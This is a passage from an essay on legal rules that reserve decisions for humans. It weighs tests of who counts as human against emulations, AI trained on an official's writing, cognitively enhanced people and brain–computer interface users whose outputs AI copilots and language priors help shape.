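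Birth already plays this role in the federal definition, but a drafter who relies on it should word the rule carefully. Gervais uses "natural-born" for anyone carried in a woman's womb, including those conceived in a laboratory. If artificial wombs ever work, that wording would exclude children born from them, so requiring descent from human parents is safer.

The emulation passes only if scanning preserves the person, and philosophers disagree about whether it does. A drafter could avoid that dispute by requiring only that the emulation's structure derive from a born human's brain. This rule would be easy to apply, but it wouldn't limit how much an emulation could change and still count as human. If a company copied the emulated official, edited the copy to work faster, and repeated this a thousand times, the last version would still qualify, even if it no longer resembled the official in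 any way that was a reason to reserve the decision for humans.

A continuity test also has to exclude records as a link to a born human. The trained AI's behaviour derives from a born human through letters and emails. If that were enough to count as human, ordinary language models would count too, because they derive from the writing of millions of born humans.

### Capacities

Many philosophers would judge deciders by what they can do or experience rather than by their origins. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, name sentience and the capacity for self-governance as the usual criteria for natural personhood. Hoel and Aguirre require a unified consciousness that lasts over time and includes both good and bad experiences. Gervais describes a behavioural test by Hubbard. A candidate must be able to interact with its environment, think and communicate in complex ways,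 have a sense of itself and care about its own plans, and live with others on the basis of mutual self-interest.

The strongest argument for tests based on capacities is that capacities are worth caring about. Species membership is a biological fact that needs some further reason to matter. Capacities might supply that reason, because someone who can suffer or govern their own life has an obvious claim to consideration.

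Criteria based on capacities work less well as a test for human-decision rules. Alexander and Simon judge that today's language models do not meet the leading criteria, but think that future systems may. If one did, a rule that reserved decisions for anyone with the right capacities would have to let it decide, and so would no longer reserve those decisions for humans. Anyone who wants that result should argue for it openly rather than bring it about through a definition of "human".

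Both tests also have a problem with evidence. Hubbard's version relies on behaviour, which regulators can observe. But the company trained its AI on the writing of someone who had plans and a sense of self, so the AI would talk as if it had them whether or not it did. A consciousness requirement avoids this problem, but nobody knows how to establish whether a system is conscious. Hoel and Aguirre think the architecture of current neural networks makes consciousness unlikely, but they don't rule out artificial consciousness. A faithful emulation would have a different architecture, and experts would probably disagree for years about whether it was conscious.

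Capacity tests also risk excluding some humans. Gervais avoids this by treating newborn babies and people who have lost the power of speech as members of a category that normally has the relevant abilities. The problem is less serious when the rule only reserves decisions for humans, because newborns would not be making those decisions anyway. But a capacity test could still remove adults with mild cognitive disabilities from work they do well. It could also suggest that enhanced people are more human than everyone else, although their moral status is a separate dispute.

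### Gervais's test and the human way of thinking

In his essay, Gervais tries to give courts a usable way to distinguish humans from machines. His idea is that two deciders can reach the same answer in different ways, only one of which may be human. He argues that courts should look at how an entity thinks as well as what it can do, because machines already match or beat people at many tasks that once seemed distinctively human.

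Gervais's test has two stages. A court first considers whether the decision came from human thinking and control. If it did, the court does not need to classify the entity, and Gervais accepts that AI increasingly informs human thinking. If the court instead attributes the decision to a machine or to something like a cyborg, which is part human and part machine, it then classifies the entity, which counts as human if it is "a biological embodiment with the ability to be rational and moral". Experts in neuroscience, linguistics and philosophy could help the court decide.

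In an ordinary lawsuit, it is sensible to decide authorship before status, because this lets the court avoid the hard question of status in most cases. This order works less well for a rule that reserves decisions for humans. To find that a decision came from human thinking, the court must already have some idea of which thinkers are human, and in a case about an emulation the parties would dispute whether the emulation is one of them.

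Gervais bases the biological requirement on research into how bodies contribute to thought. The brain constantly receives signals about the state of the heart, gut and other organs (interoception), and these signals help shape emotions and choices. On this view, a machine without a body could reach the same conclusion as a person, but not by the same kind of thinking.

He then applies the test to a series of cases. A person with an AI-powered limb is human, even if the limb makes them faster than any ordinary runner. So is someone whose brain chip lets them recite the first 500,000 digits of π, far more than anyone has managed from memory. Gervais thinks this case is clear, though he concedes that a casino might have to bar such a person from blackjack. The woman with the memory implant would therefore pass easily.

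Gervais's answer changes when surgeons transfer a person's brain into an artificial vessel. He holds that the result is the same individual but no longer human, because it has lost its biology and its interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state. He finds intermediate cases less clear, such as a machine with a "brain" made from a person's tissue. He does not discuss someone with half the brain replaced. Such a person would probably pass his test, because they keep their body, its internal signals and their ability to reason morally, though Gervais warns that changes to the brain matter more than changes to other parts.

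A faithful emulation would fail this test, because if a living brain in an artificial body is not human, a computer model of a brain is even less likely to qualify. Gervais adds that he would draw the same line even if a machine one day seemed to show moral autonomy, because biology and morality are both essential.

Yet an emulation could satisfy much of the reasoning behind the biological requirement. Suppose the engineers also model the heart, the gut and the hormones. If the model is accurate, the emulation reaches its decisions by the same steps as the original official, but in a different material. Before it refuses a desperate claimant, its simulated stomach tightens, and the tightening influences the decision. Gervais can still insist on living tissue, but the neuroscience he cites shows only that bodily signals matter to human thought, not that they must come from cells.

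Gervais's answer about the artificial vessel is also hard to accept for a rule that reserves decisions for humans. Suppose a judge's body is crushed in an accident and doctors keep the living brain working in an artificial body. The judge still remembers the law, the pending cases and thirty years of hearings. In Gervais's view, the doctors have saved the individual, but the judge is no longer human and so would have to leave the bench. A rule meant to ensure shared fate might support that result, since the judge may no longer face hunger or illness, but a rule meant to ensure accountability or careful judgement would not.

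If a drafter drops the biological requirement, the remaining test is whether the decider's thinking is organised in the same way as human thinking. A faithful emulation passes and the trained AI fails, and no other test in the table separates the two so directly. The trained AI might agree with the official it was trained to imitate on 98 of 100 old files and still badly misjudge the first claim from a flooded town, because it learned the pattern of past answers and not what the official was considering. An accurate emulation should handle the new claim as the official would have, including any mistakes the official would have made.

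This version of the test requires somebody to verify the organisation. Nobody can tell from an emulation's decisions alone whether the scan was good, and the company selling the emulation would have an interest in claiming it was. Until independent experts can check such claims, this version is better suited to a future amendment than to a rule that must work now.

### Acceptance by a community

The last test is based on how others treat the decider. Gervais discusses the relational view, which he associates with the philosopher David Gunkel. On this view, moral status comes from an encounter with another being, and we may owe it a response before we understand its inner workings. People treat each other in a similar way, since nobody examines a colleague's brain before accepting them as human. The test is also appealing for a rule meant to protect self-government, because a community has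 good reason to choose its own members.

Gervais points out that those who made the law used their power to exclude some human beings, including slaves and women who wanted to vote. A test that depends on acceptance would have approved those exclusions at the time. It could also admit AIs that people have grown attached to. Alexander and Simon cite a Center for Democracy and Technology survey of about 1,000 American high-school students, in which 19% reported that they or someone they knew had been in a "romantic relationship" with an AI. A family might likewise welcome an AI trained on a dead relative's letters, and companies can design products to win affection.

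Acceptance by formal decision is safer than acceptance out of affection. A parliament, for example, could vote to admit emulations to a particular office after public debate, and could reverse the vote later. The rule would still need a core group whom no vote could exclude, or the old abuses could return.

### Why the law wants a yes or no

Gervais accepts that humanness may be a matter of degree, but he expects the law to classify each entity as either human or not, for practical reasons. The benefits agency must either stop a claimant's payment or continue it. If the decider was 70% human, the agency cannot treat the decision as 70% valid. People also need to know in advance whose signature counts, and a judge must decide a case even if philosophers have not settled the question.

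Gradual replacement makes any line look arbitrary. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of a brain in each of 100 operations. No single operation seems to turn a human into a machine, yet by the end no biological brain remains. A drafter could set the limit at half, but would also have to choose what to measure. The cerebellum makes up only about a tenth of the brain's mass but contains about four-fifths of its neurons, so replacing it alone would exceed a 50% limit measured by neurons but not one measured by mass.

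An arbitrary line is sometimes still worth having. People do not suddenly become wise enough to vote at eighteen, but a fixed age is cheaper to administer and harder to abuse than an examination. The comparison is weaker for a limit on brain prostheses, because a patient near the limit might have to choose between a needed operation and their job, while someone too young to vote only has to wait.

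Forrest points out that legal personhood has had gradations, with some people having more rights than others. Much of that history is shameful, but a milder version could be useful here. Whether a decider qualifies would still be a yes-or-no question, but the answer could depend on the kind of decision. The law might let a decider whose human status is in doubt make decisions that are easy to reverse, such as charging a late-payment fee, while reserving imprisonment or the use of force for deciders whose status nobody disputes.

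### Matching the test to the purpose

Existing legal status suits a rule meant to ensure accountability, because courts can fine or imprison only those whom the law recognises. If the aim is shared fate, a species test is the closest match, because hunger and illness threaten living bodies. A formal vote of the community suits the aim of self-government. If the aim is a check independent of AI, the most relevant test is whether the decider thinks in a human way, regardless of biology, provided that someone can verify this.

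A drafter who cares only about accurate decisions should set a standard of competence and leave out the word "human", because the most accurate decider may fail every test of who is human.

For most rules written today, "natural person" is the best starting point, but it needs two additions. The rule should specify that implants and prostheses do not affect a person's status, which protects both the woman with the memory implant and the man with half his brain replaced. It should also specify whether emulations count. Otherwise the answer may depend on how a court reads "machine" in a law written with chatbots in mind.

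## Judging decisions by cognitively enhanced people

The woman with the memory implant passes all six tests of who is human, and so would most enhanced people. Enhancement here excludes anything that takes part in the decision. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) describes a common distinction between enhancements and tools. A calculator does the sum for its user, while an enhancement improves the user's own thinking. The woman's implant helps her remember a file but doesn't suggest what to do about it. If it did, it would be closer to an AI copilot.

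Becht (2020), in *The brain-computer interface*, presented a draft resolution for a committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. One of its principles for neurotechnology is that people acting on their "natural (as opposed to enhanced or symbiotic) consciousness" must remain society's only decision-makers. The draft does not define an enhanced consciousness. It would probably still bar the woman from her post, but not a colleague whose memory improved just as much from a pill, since pills are not usually considered neurotechnology. The same principle says that these devices should not stop people from acting freely and being responsible for what they do. That is a good reason to examine what a particular device does, but a better memory doesn't make anyone less free or responsible.

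### What enhancement can do now

Reviews of enhancement usually report a standardised mean difference, which is the gap between treated and untreated groups divided by the typical spread of scores. A difference of 0.2 would move an average person to about the 58th percentile, or add 3 points on an IQ scale.

Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, combined 47 studies of people who were not sleep-deprived. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, improved overall performance by 0.21 standard deviations, with larger gains in recall (0.43) and sustained attention (0.42). Modafinil, a wakefulness drug, improved it by 0.12, and dextroamphetamine had no detectable effect.

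Most of these tests measure one ability at a time, while an official deciding a case needs several at once. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave 40 adults a more demanding puzzle, in which they had to choose the most valuable combination of items that stayed under a weight limit. Each participant tried the same three drugs and a placebo in separate sessions. On the drugs they generally worked longer and moved more items, but their choices became more random and the combinations they chose were worth slightly less. Participants whose moves were more productive than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs. If professional work is similar, people who are already good at their jobs may gain least from these drugs, or even get worse. But the participants took single doses, and regular users may respond differently.

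*Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting* (Sambeth, Toth and Blokland, 2025) reports a trial in which 75 students took methylphenidate before studying four texts, before an exam on those texts the next day, or not at all. The three groups' results did not differ significantly. However, with about 25 students in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, so it does not rule out a gain as small as the one Roberts and colleagues found.

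Weak electrical stimulation through the scalp has a similarly small effect. *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 trials in healthy adults. Mental training with real stimulation improved working memory more than the same training with fake stimulation, with an effect size of 0.19. The gain was smaller and not statistically significant on tasks that people had not practised. Healthy people gain about as much from ordinary cognitive interventions. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Cognitive Interventions for Healthy and Mild Cognitive Impairment*, a review of earlier meta-analyses, found an effect size of 0.23 for these interventions.

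Implants have produced larger improvements, but mainly in people with poor memories. Zhang, Ezzyat and colleagues (2026), in *Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation*, studied 50 people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. A computer stimulated their brains at moments when they seemed to be storing words badly, and recall rose by 12.4%. People with below-average recall gained 21.5%, while those with better recall had no reliable gain. An earlier trial of a different implant reported an improvement of about 35%, but in only eight patients. Mo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, warn that others have generalised too freely from small trials like this one. Their review covers only medical uses because there is no ethical consensus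 on enhancement.

Companies already sell genetic selection of embryos. Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*, reports that Nucleus Genomics claims to find a 14-point IQ gap between a couple's embryos. Because this is the spread between embryos, choosing the highest-scoring one would gain less than 14 points over a random choice. A critical analysis, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, estimates a gain of about 6 points from choosing the best of ten embryos. For comparison, one person's scores on two IQ tests a month apart differ by 8 points on average. Even the 6-point estimate may be too high, because genetic scores for cognitive traits predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers, according to the review *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*.

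An average person with all of these enhancements would still be well within the ordinary human range. Nobody has yet produced a person as far above today's best judges as those judges are above the average adult. Such a person would pass nearly every test of who is human, because none of the tests sets an upper limit on ability. They might fail a test that requires a human way of thinking if they reasoned very differently from other people, or a test of acceptance if the community rejected them.

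### Could enhancement create a higher moral status?

Some philosophers worry that greatly enhanced people could have a higher moral status than ordinary people. A being's moral status is how much it counts morally in its own right. Most people think that a person has a higher status than a sheep, and a sheep a higher status than a rock. If enhanced people ranked higher still, it might seem odd to reserve important decisions for ordinary people.

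*Why is it possible to enhance moral status* (Agar 2012) sets out the main positions. The philosopher Allen Buchanan thinks that no being has a higher moral status than a person. He defines persons as beings who can reason about what to do and hold one another accountable. He treats this capacity as a threshold, so having more of it does not raise a being's status. Someone whose practical reasoning improved enormously would therefore be "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being". Buchanan accepts that a higher status is not a contradiction, but he is not convinced unless someone can describe what it would take to reach it.

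Thomas Douglas distinguishes two kinds of threshold. Above a strong threshold, no improvement can raise a being's status. Above a weak one, moderate improvements make no difference but very large ones might. Agar compares weak thresholds to a language school that sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Two intermediate students can differ a good deal and stay in the same class, but one who improves enough moves up.

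The equality of everyone now alive is consistent with both kinds of threshold, so present evidence cannot settle which is right. For example, *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'* found that people with extremely high or low genetic scores for general ability differed from others only in degree. Both Buchanan and someone who thinks the next threshold lies far above the present human range would expect this.

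Jeff McMahan tries to explain how a being could have a higher moral status than persons. He argues that the inviolability often attributed to persons comes in degrees, so other beings could have more of it. In an extreme emergency, it can be right to sacrifice a few people, such as workers at a nuclear plant whose deaths would save a whole town. There could be beings whom it would be wrong to sacrifice even to save that many. McMahan's argument shows that a higher status is conceivable, but not that intelligence would confer it.

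Agar goes further and argues that higher statuses probably exist. We already know of three levels, occupied by rocks, sentient animals and persons, and he thinks it would be surprising if there were no further level, since practical reasoning could improve without limit. He argues that we cannot describe the higher level because anyone who fully understood the reasoning that defined it would be able to do that reasoning, and would already be there. He concludes that we should defer to sincere and much cleverer beings about whether the level exists, as a student defers to a better mathematician.

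Three levels of moral status are not much evidence, as Agar partly concedes. The levels also seem to mark new kinds of ability, first feeling and then answering for one's reasons, so they give little support to the idea that more of the same ability would produce another level. Deferring to enhanced people is also risky because they would be ruling on their own importance. On Agar's account, ordinary people could not check their reasoning at all, whereas a weaker mathematician can often check a proof line by line.

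Other philosophers disagree about how radical enhancement would affect moral status. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* argues that anyone who bases moral status on respect for persons must accept that radically enhanced people would have a higher status. *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer* argues that radical enhancement could lower it.

Agar himself does not want enhanced people in charge. He thinks it would be wrong to risk creating anyone with a higher status, because ordinary people would lose some of their protection. Humans experiment on monkeys to treat human diseases, and beings of a higher status might be equally entitled to experiment on us. His argument is a reason to be cautious about creating such beings, but it does not bear on whether a person with a better memory may decide a benefits claim.

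Even if a higher moral status were possible, it would bring more protection, not a right to decide for others. A child has the same moral status as an adult but cannot be a judge, and a judge has no higher status than the defendant.

Enhanced people could also claim power on the grounds that they would decide better. This is a good reason to prefer them for particular tasks, as it is for any skilled candidate, but a poor reason to let them rule. Knowing better than a patient what the patient should eat doesn't entitle a dietitian to choose the patient's meals. Agar's point about understanding also creates a practical difficulty. If nobody else could follow an enhanced judge's reasons, claimants could not contest them and an ordinary appeal court could not review them. A rule meant to ensure accountability should therefore require reasons that an unenhanced reviewer can check, even if this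 sometimes excludes a correct decision that only the enhanced judge can understand.

### An enhanced minority in every post

A human-decision rule usually applies to each decider separately. If every judge in a country had an expensive enhancement that only 5% of the population shared, the rule would still be satisfied because every judge would be human, even though none would be unenhanced like the other 95% of the population.

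How likely this is depends on the size of the enhancement and on how the state chooses its officials. Suppose 5% of adults have an enhancement that raises their score on a selection test by two standard deviations, equivalent to 30 IQ points. An agency appoints only people who reach a score that about 1 in 740 unenhanced people reach. If everybody applies, the enhanced 5% will take about 86% of the posts. If the enhancement were only as strong as methylphenidate, they would take about 9%.

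The agency could instead set the pass mark at the average unenhanced score and draw names by lot from everybody who passed. The enhanced 5% would then take about 9% of the posts, even with the stronger enhancement. However, the officials would be less able on average, which matters more for surgeons than for juries.

Unequal access makes domination by a minority more likely. In *Optimized Offspring*, D'Agostino (2026) observes that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others cannot buy. Demand may grow. In *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly*, Dolan (2026) reports a study in which 1,467 Americans, asked to choose between two embryos, avoided a high risk of low intelligence almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease.

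An enhanced minority's decisions would still be human, just as judges' decisions are human even though judges come disproportionately from privileged families. Letting this minority decide would not break a rule meant only to secure accurate decisions, and might serve it well. But it could defeat the purpose of a rule meant to ensure self-government or shared fate. For example, the minority would decide whether the public should pay for other people's enhancements, and few of its members would know what it was like to live without them.

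### How people see the enhanced

Experiments suggest that people sometimes see enhanced people as less human. In *Human or Robot?*, Castelo, Schmitt and Sarvary (2019) ran three studies on products that raise mental ability. They measured dehumanization as how far participants denied that a user could feel emotions and likened the user to a robot. In the first study, participants dehumanized people who used a product to exceed normal ability, but not people who used the same product to recover a lost ability. Dehumanization also made participants less interested in using such products themselves.

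In the second study, participants no longer dehumanized a user when they learned that the person had enhanced themselves to help others. The third study, an online advertising campaign, supported using this motive to sell the products.

These results are a strong reason not to let public perception decide who is human. Suppose two surgeons have identical implants, one to save more patients and the other to earn more money. Participants like those in the second study might see only the second surgeon as robotic, even though both surgeons' brains and abilities have changed in the same way.

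In *Served by a cyborg*, Hess, Mende and colleagues ran three studies on customers' reactions to employees with enhancement technology. They found that customers could see such employees as both superhuman and less than human. Their measures included warmth, competence, satisfaction and loyalty. The 2024 working paper from the same project used online experiments with exoskeletons and smart glasses, in healthcare and in shops. These devices are worn, and an exoskeleton adds strength rather than intelligence, so the results may not carry over to memory implants.

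People seem to care about the method of enhancement as well as its effect. *Pills or Push-Ups?* concluded that the public regards drugs as fundamentally different from exercise, sleep and computer training, even though drugs do not improve thinking more than those methods do.

How claimants perceive an official still matters when the rule is meant to give people a hearing. A claimant who sees the official as robotic may feel that nobody listened, even if the official listened carefully. None of these studies examined legal or official decisions, so an agency could test this by asking claimants about real hearings. If it found a problem, it could explain what the enhancement does or offer the claimant a different official, but it should not conclude that the official isn't human.

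### Could professionals have a duty to enhance?

According to Cherry and Fan's *Human Enhancement, Bioethics, and Moral Diversity* (2026), some supporters of enhancement think it may be morally required because natural talents are unequally distributed and enhancement could level the playing field. Judges and surgeons might have a different kind of duty to use enhancement, owed to the people their mistakes would harm.

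We already expect surgeons to sleep before operating and to wear glasses if they need them. Suppose a surgeon makes 4 serious errors in every 1,000 operations, and a safe pill would halve that number. Over a career of 10,000 operations, refusing the pill would harm 20 more patients. This refusal seems no more acceptable than refusing to wear glasses.

No current drug is known to do anything like this. Methylphenidate's small gains were measured in laboratory tests, and the puzzle experiment suggests that it could make skilled people perform worse. An average benefit would not be enough to give everyone a duty to take a drug, because a drug can help most surgeons while harming the best ones. An employer would need evidence about the particular task, and preferably about the particular person.

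A duty would also pressure people to accept bodily risks. Erler and Müller list scarring, bleeding, infection and brain damage among the dangers of invasive brain–computer interfaces. Workers also can't take off an implant at the end of a shift, as they can with glasses. Erler and Müller think coercion is most worrying in the armed forces, where members must obey orders, and less likely in civilian jobs for now.

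Finally, enhancement could become a condition of holding office. Anyone who refused for medical or religious reasons would have to leave, and an enhanced minority would be more likely to hold every post. Becht's draft opposes giving users of neurotechnology any privileged or superior status. That principle counts against requiring an implant for a post that an unenhanced person can fill well, though it would not stop a hospital from hiring the safest surgeon.

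A duty to use an enhancement might be justified if the enhancement prevented serious harm, carried little risk, and worked better than alternatives such as rest, training or a second opinion. Even then, people who refused should usually be able to move to work where their errors would do less damage. The case is weaker for judges than for surgeons, because there is often no agreed way to count a judge's errors.

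### Checking an enhanced person's decisions

Anyone applying a rule that reserves decisions for humans should treat it as settled that an enhanced person counts as human. If an agency reopened the question whenever an official took a new drug or received an implant, losing claimants would have a reason to investigate officials' medical histories. The agency should instead ask whether the circumstances of the enhancement undermine what the rule protects.

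A review of such decisions can begin with whether the decider consented to the enhancement. Suppose a ministry makes its benefits officials take a drug that speeds up their work by dulling their distress at refusing people. The officials are still human, but the ministry has changed how they decide in a way that suits its budget. If the rule reserving these decisions for humans was meant to secure sympathy or independence, a reviewer could reasonably set aside refusals made under the drug policy. If an employer merely pressed someone to take a drug that improved their concentration, the employee should have a remedy, but there would be little reason to cancel their decisions.

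The official should also be able to stop using the enhancement. Under Becht's draft, technology should not prevent people from freely deciding whether to keep using it, and special care is needed where stopping could cause distress. An agency that encourages the woman to get a memory implant should therefore guarantee her a suitable job if she later has it switched off. People enhanced before birth could not consent and cannot reverse the change. Neither check should count against them, because barring them would punish them for their parents' choices.

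Dependence on a supplier creates a conflict of interest. If the woman's memory implant works only while she pays for a subscription, the company could threaten to cancel it or change its terms. She should declare the arrangement and leave cases involving the company to someone else, as an official who owned its shares would. The agency should also know who can alter the implant's software and have a plan in case the company goes bankrupt.

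The last check applies to the deciding body as a whole, because no single appointment reveals that a minority holds every post. A court or agency could publish the share of its deciders who have large enhancements, without naming them, and compare it with the share in the population. It need not count ordinary stimulants, whose effects are too small to matter much. If the gap is wide and the rule is meant to protect self-government or shared fate, the body should change how it recruits or reserve some places for unenhanced people.

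## Judging decisions made through a brain–computer interface

A memory implant may help its user reach a decision, but the user still announces it by speaking, typing or signing. A BCI communicates the decision by decoding the user's brain activity. If it misreads that activity, it can turn a refusal into an approval or register an approval before the user has decided anything.

Whether a BCI user counts as human is rarely in question, since BCI users pass all six tests as easily as the woman with the memory implant does. Koecke (2025), in *Merging man and machine*, takes a similar view of a much harder case, a soldier whose brain signals fire a gun before the soldier is aware of them. Koecke argues that this soldier becomes part of a weapon system but not a weapon, because the soldier stays conscious and can end the connection at any time.

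Once a rule includes the sentence proposed earlier on implants and prostheses, only the authorship question remains. That question is hard to answer for brain–computer interface users because the device helps produce every word and click.

### From intention to output

Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) describe a speech BCI in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*. Its user is paralysed by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, and few people can understand his speech.

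When he tries to speak, 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech movements record the activity of nearby neurons. Every 80 milliseconds a neural network, the decoder, estimates how likely each English speech sound is. Language models then search a vocabulary of more than 125,000 words for the most probable sequence, and the sentence appears on a screen. He can correct it, rate its accuracy, have a synthetic copy of his old voice read it aloud, or send it to his computer as text. Other decoders turn imagined hand movements into cursor movements and clicks.

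Other devices use different signals. Mass General Brigham's *brain computer interface enables rapid communication for paralyzed people* describes a typing implant that detects attempted finger movements and matches them to the keys of an ordinary keyboard. A predictive language model then corrects the result. Some devices read signals through the scalp, which avoids surgery, but the signal is much weaker and the software has to infer more.

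A decision can go wrong at any of these steps. According to *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs* (van Stuijvenberg, Samlal and colleagues, 2024), the brain uses overlapping areas to produce and hear speech, so a device may decode what the user hears instead of what the user means to say. If an official used such a device in a benefits hearing, a claimant's plea could in principle appear in the official's output. The decoder can also mistake one sound for another, a language model can replace a rare word with a common one, and a copilot can complete an action that the user was only considering.

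Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues distinguish executory control, which is control over whether the device produces an output and roughly what it is, from guidance control, which is control over how the output unfolds. An official who only has to approve or refuse mainly needs executory control, but one who must also give reasons needs guidance control too, because people often work out what they think while putting it into words. A device may therefore give an official enough control to approve or refuse, but too little to explain the decision.

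Language models can correct what the decoder has already read or predict what the user will want next. Sankaran, Moses and colleagues (2023), in *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses*, compare these roles to autocorrect and autocomplete. When the brain signal is poor, correction usually brings the output closer to what the user meant. Prediction saves time, but the user may give up some control. Sankaran and colleagues think that confidence in the output may matter more than speed in settings such as legal testimony.

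*无需逐字拼写* (张, 2026) describes ChatBCI-Assist, an experimental BCI from Rutgers University in which a language model suggests whole phrases and the user picks one through a cap of scalp electrodes. Users communicated nearly three times as fast as with ordinary dictionary prediction, and they could always spell letter by letter instead. A ready-made polite request is enough for someone who wants a glass of water. But an official who has to explain a refusal could easily pick the closest of several plausible reasons instead of spelling out the real one.

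### What a rule against BCI users would do

The man in Card and colleagues' study used his BCI at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, with no researcher present, and kept working full-time. His carers needed about 20 minutes a day to connect the equipment. He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute. Before the implant, he managed 6.8 words a minute through an expert interpreter and 6.3 with a head-controlled mouse. At these rates, a 280-word explanation takes him 5 minutes with the BCI and about 41 minutes through the interpreter.

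The technology has improved quickly. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a survey, lists a 2021 device that reached about 15 words a minute with a vocabulary of 50 words and got roughly a quarter of them wrong. When Card and colleagues asked their participant to repeat set sentences aloud, the BCI got more than 99% of the words right. Accuracy fell to 96.5% when he made the speech movements silently, which was faster and which he found less tiring.

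His own conversation was harder to decode. He rated 53.3% of sentences as right immediately, corrected another 12.9%, and rated 26.1% as mostly correct. The rest, about one sentence in thirteen, were wrong. A friend can ask what a garbled sentence meant, but a missing "not" in an official decision reverses the outcome, so nobody should treat the raw output of such a device as a decision. The ratings also indicate that he could spot most of the errors himself, although the researchers had no independent way to check his ratings.

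A rule that limited reserved decisions to people without implants would bar this man from every such decision, however accurate his device became. Doing without the device would not guarantee that he could express himself more directly, because he would have to use a slow mouse or an interpreter, who also has to guess what he means. The study covers only one person, so it does not establish that other users would do as well. That is a reason to assess each user with their own device and procedure rather than exclude everyone with an implant.

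### When a copilot shares the controls

The evidence that copilots help is strong, though small in scale. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes an experiment with four people, one of them paralysed from the waist down. They wore caps of scalp electrodes while an AI system with a camera inferred what they were trying to do. They had to move a cursor to eight targets, holding it on each for half a second, and move four blocks with a robotic arm. Everyone was significantly faster with the copilot. The paralysed participant moved the blocks in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and could not finish without it. His performance on the cursor task was 4.3 times higher with the copilot, according to the abstract of the researchers' dataset, *Data* (2025).

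The researchers set the right answers for these tasks, so a copilot that gets the cursor to the assigned target faster has plainly helped. The benefits official has no assigned target, because the rule reserves the choice between "approve" and "send back" for the official. High scores on such tasks show that a copilot can carry out a goal, but not that it avoids influencing which goal the user chooses.

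Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, give a common formula for sharing control:

output = α × machine's command + (1 − α) × user's command

At α = 0 the user has full control, and at α = 1 the machine does. If the official pushes the cursor towards "send back" and the copilot pushes equally hard towards "approve", the cursor moves slowly towards "send back" at α = 0.4 but towards "approve" at α = 0.6, even though the official is still pushing the other way. Many systems raise α as the software's confidence in its estimate of the user's goal increases. The official's copilot has learned from thousands of approvals, so it will have high confidence in "approve" for any file that looks routine, including the rare one in which the official has noticed something wrong.

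Users might notice when this happens. Collier and colleagues studied the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling what happens, by having 24 people steer a robotic arm towards objects with a joystick at different levels of assistance. More assistance improved performance but weakened the sense of agency. The arm moved only while the participant was moving the joystick, but the software influenced its direction. A log showing that the user was active at the moment of choice would therefore not show whether the user or the software had steered.

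A leading theory is that people compare the result of an action with what they expected, and feel less in control when the two differ. If so, a weak sense of agency is a useful warning, but a strong one is little evidence that the person made the decision. For example, an official who is leaning towards approval but hasn't decided may notice nothing odd when the copilot completes the move.

Collier and colleagues suggest a more objective measure, the angle between the direction the user commanded and the direction the machine took. A BCI could record the same angle, but the measure would be less reliable than with a joystick because a BCI only estimates the user's command.

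Users may not want the setting that gives the most help. Collier and colleagues cite a three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries found that full automation took less effort but were, on average, more satisfied with manual control.

### A letter that the brain signal did not favour

Language models share control in a similar way, though this is harder to see. Zhang and Liu (2026) describe a standard method in *Confidence-Ordering Reversal under Contextual Priors in Neural Decoding*. The system has one set of probabilities from the brain signal and another, called the prior, from the context. For each candidate, it raises the prior to a power that sets its weight, then multiplies the result by the probability from the brain signal. Finally, it rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

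In an invented example, a BCI user has spelled "ask about jo" and the next letter is A, B or C, since the word might be "Joan", "jobs" or "Jocelyn". The prior has its normal weight of 1.

| Letter | Likely word | Neural evidence | Language prior | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Joan | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.0200 | 0.058 |
| B | jobs | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.3150 | 0.906 |
| C | Jocelyn | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.036 |

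B wins with a probability of about 0.91, although the brain signal slightly favoured A, because the prior makes B eighteen times as likely as A. The signal was so evenly balanced that B would win even if the designer cut the prior's weight to a twentieth.

Whether this was a good result depends on what the user meant, which the table doesn't show, and the numbers are the same either way. If the user was thinking of jobs, the prior corrected a noisy signal, but if the user wanted to ask about Joan, it replaced a colleague's name with a more common word.

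A high final probability doesn't reliably show that the choice is correct either. Zhang and Liu tested a prior on brain recordings of people listening to speech, where the computer had to pick the right snippet of audio from 1,464 candidates. The prior raised accuracy from 44% to 59%, but when the right snippet had initially ranked low, a more confident final choice was less likely to be correct. A device that asked for confirmation only when its confidence was low would miss many of these errors.

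### How much of the output comes from the brain

Yesil Science's *AI corrects brain computer interface spelling errors* (2026) summarises a study in which Gorenshtein and colleagues tried to measure the two contributions in real users. They re-decoded 3,373 selections that 47 people with ALS had made with P300 spellers, which flash letters on a screen and detect the P300, a brain response that occurs when the letter the user is waiting for lights up. They combined the recorded brain signals with 25 language priors and calculated how far each source moved the system towards its final choice. The brain signal accounted for 91.4% of this movement on average.

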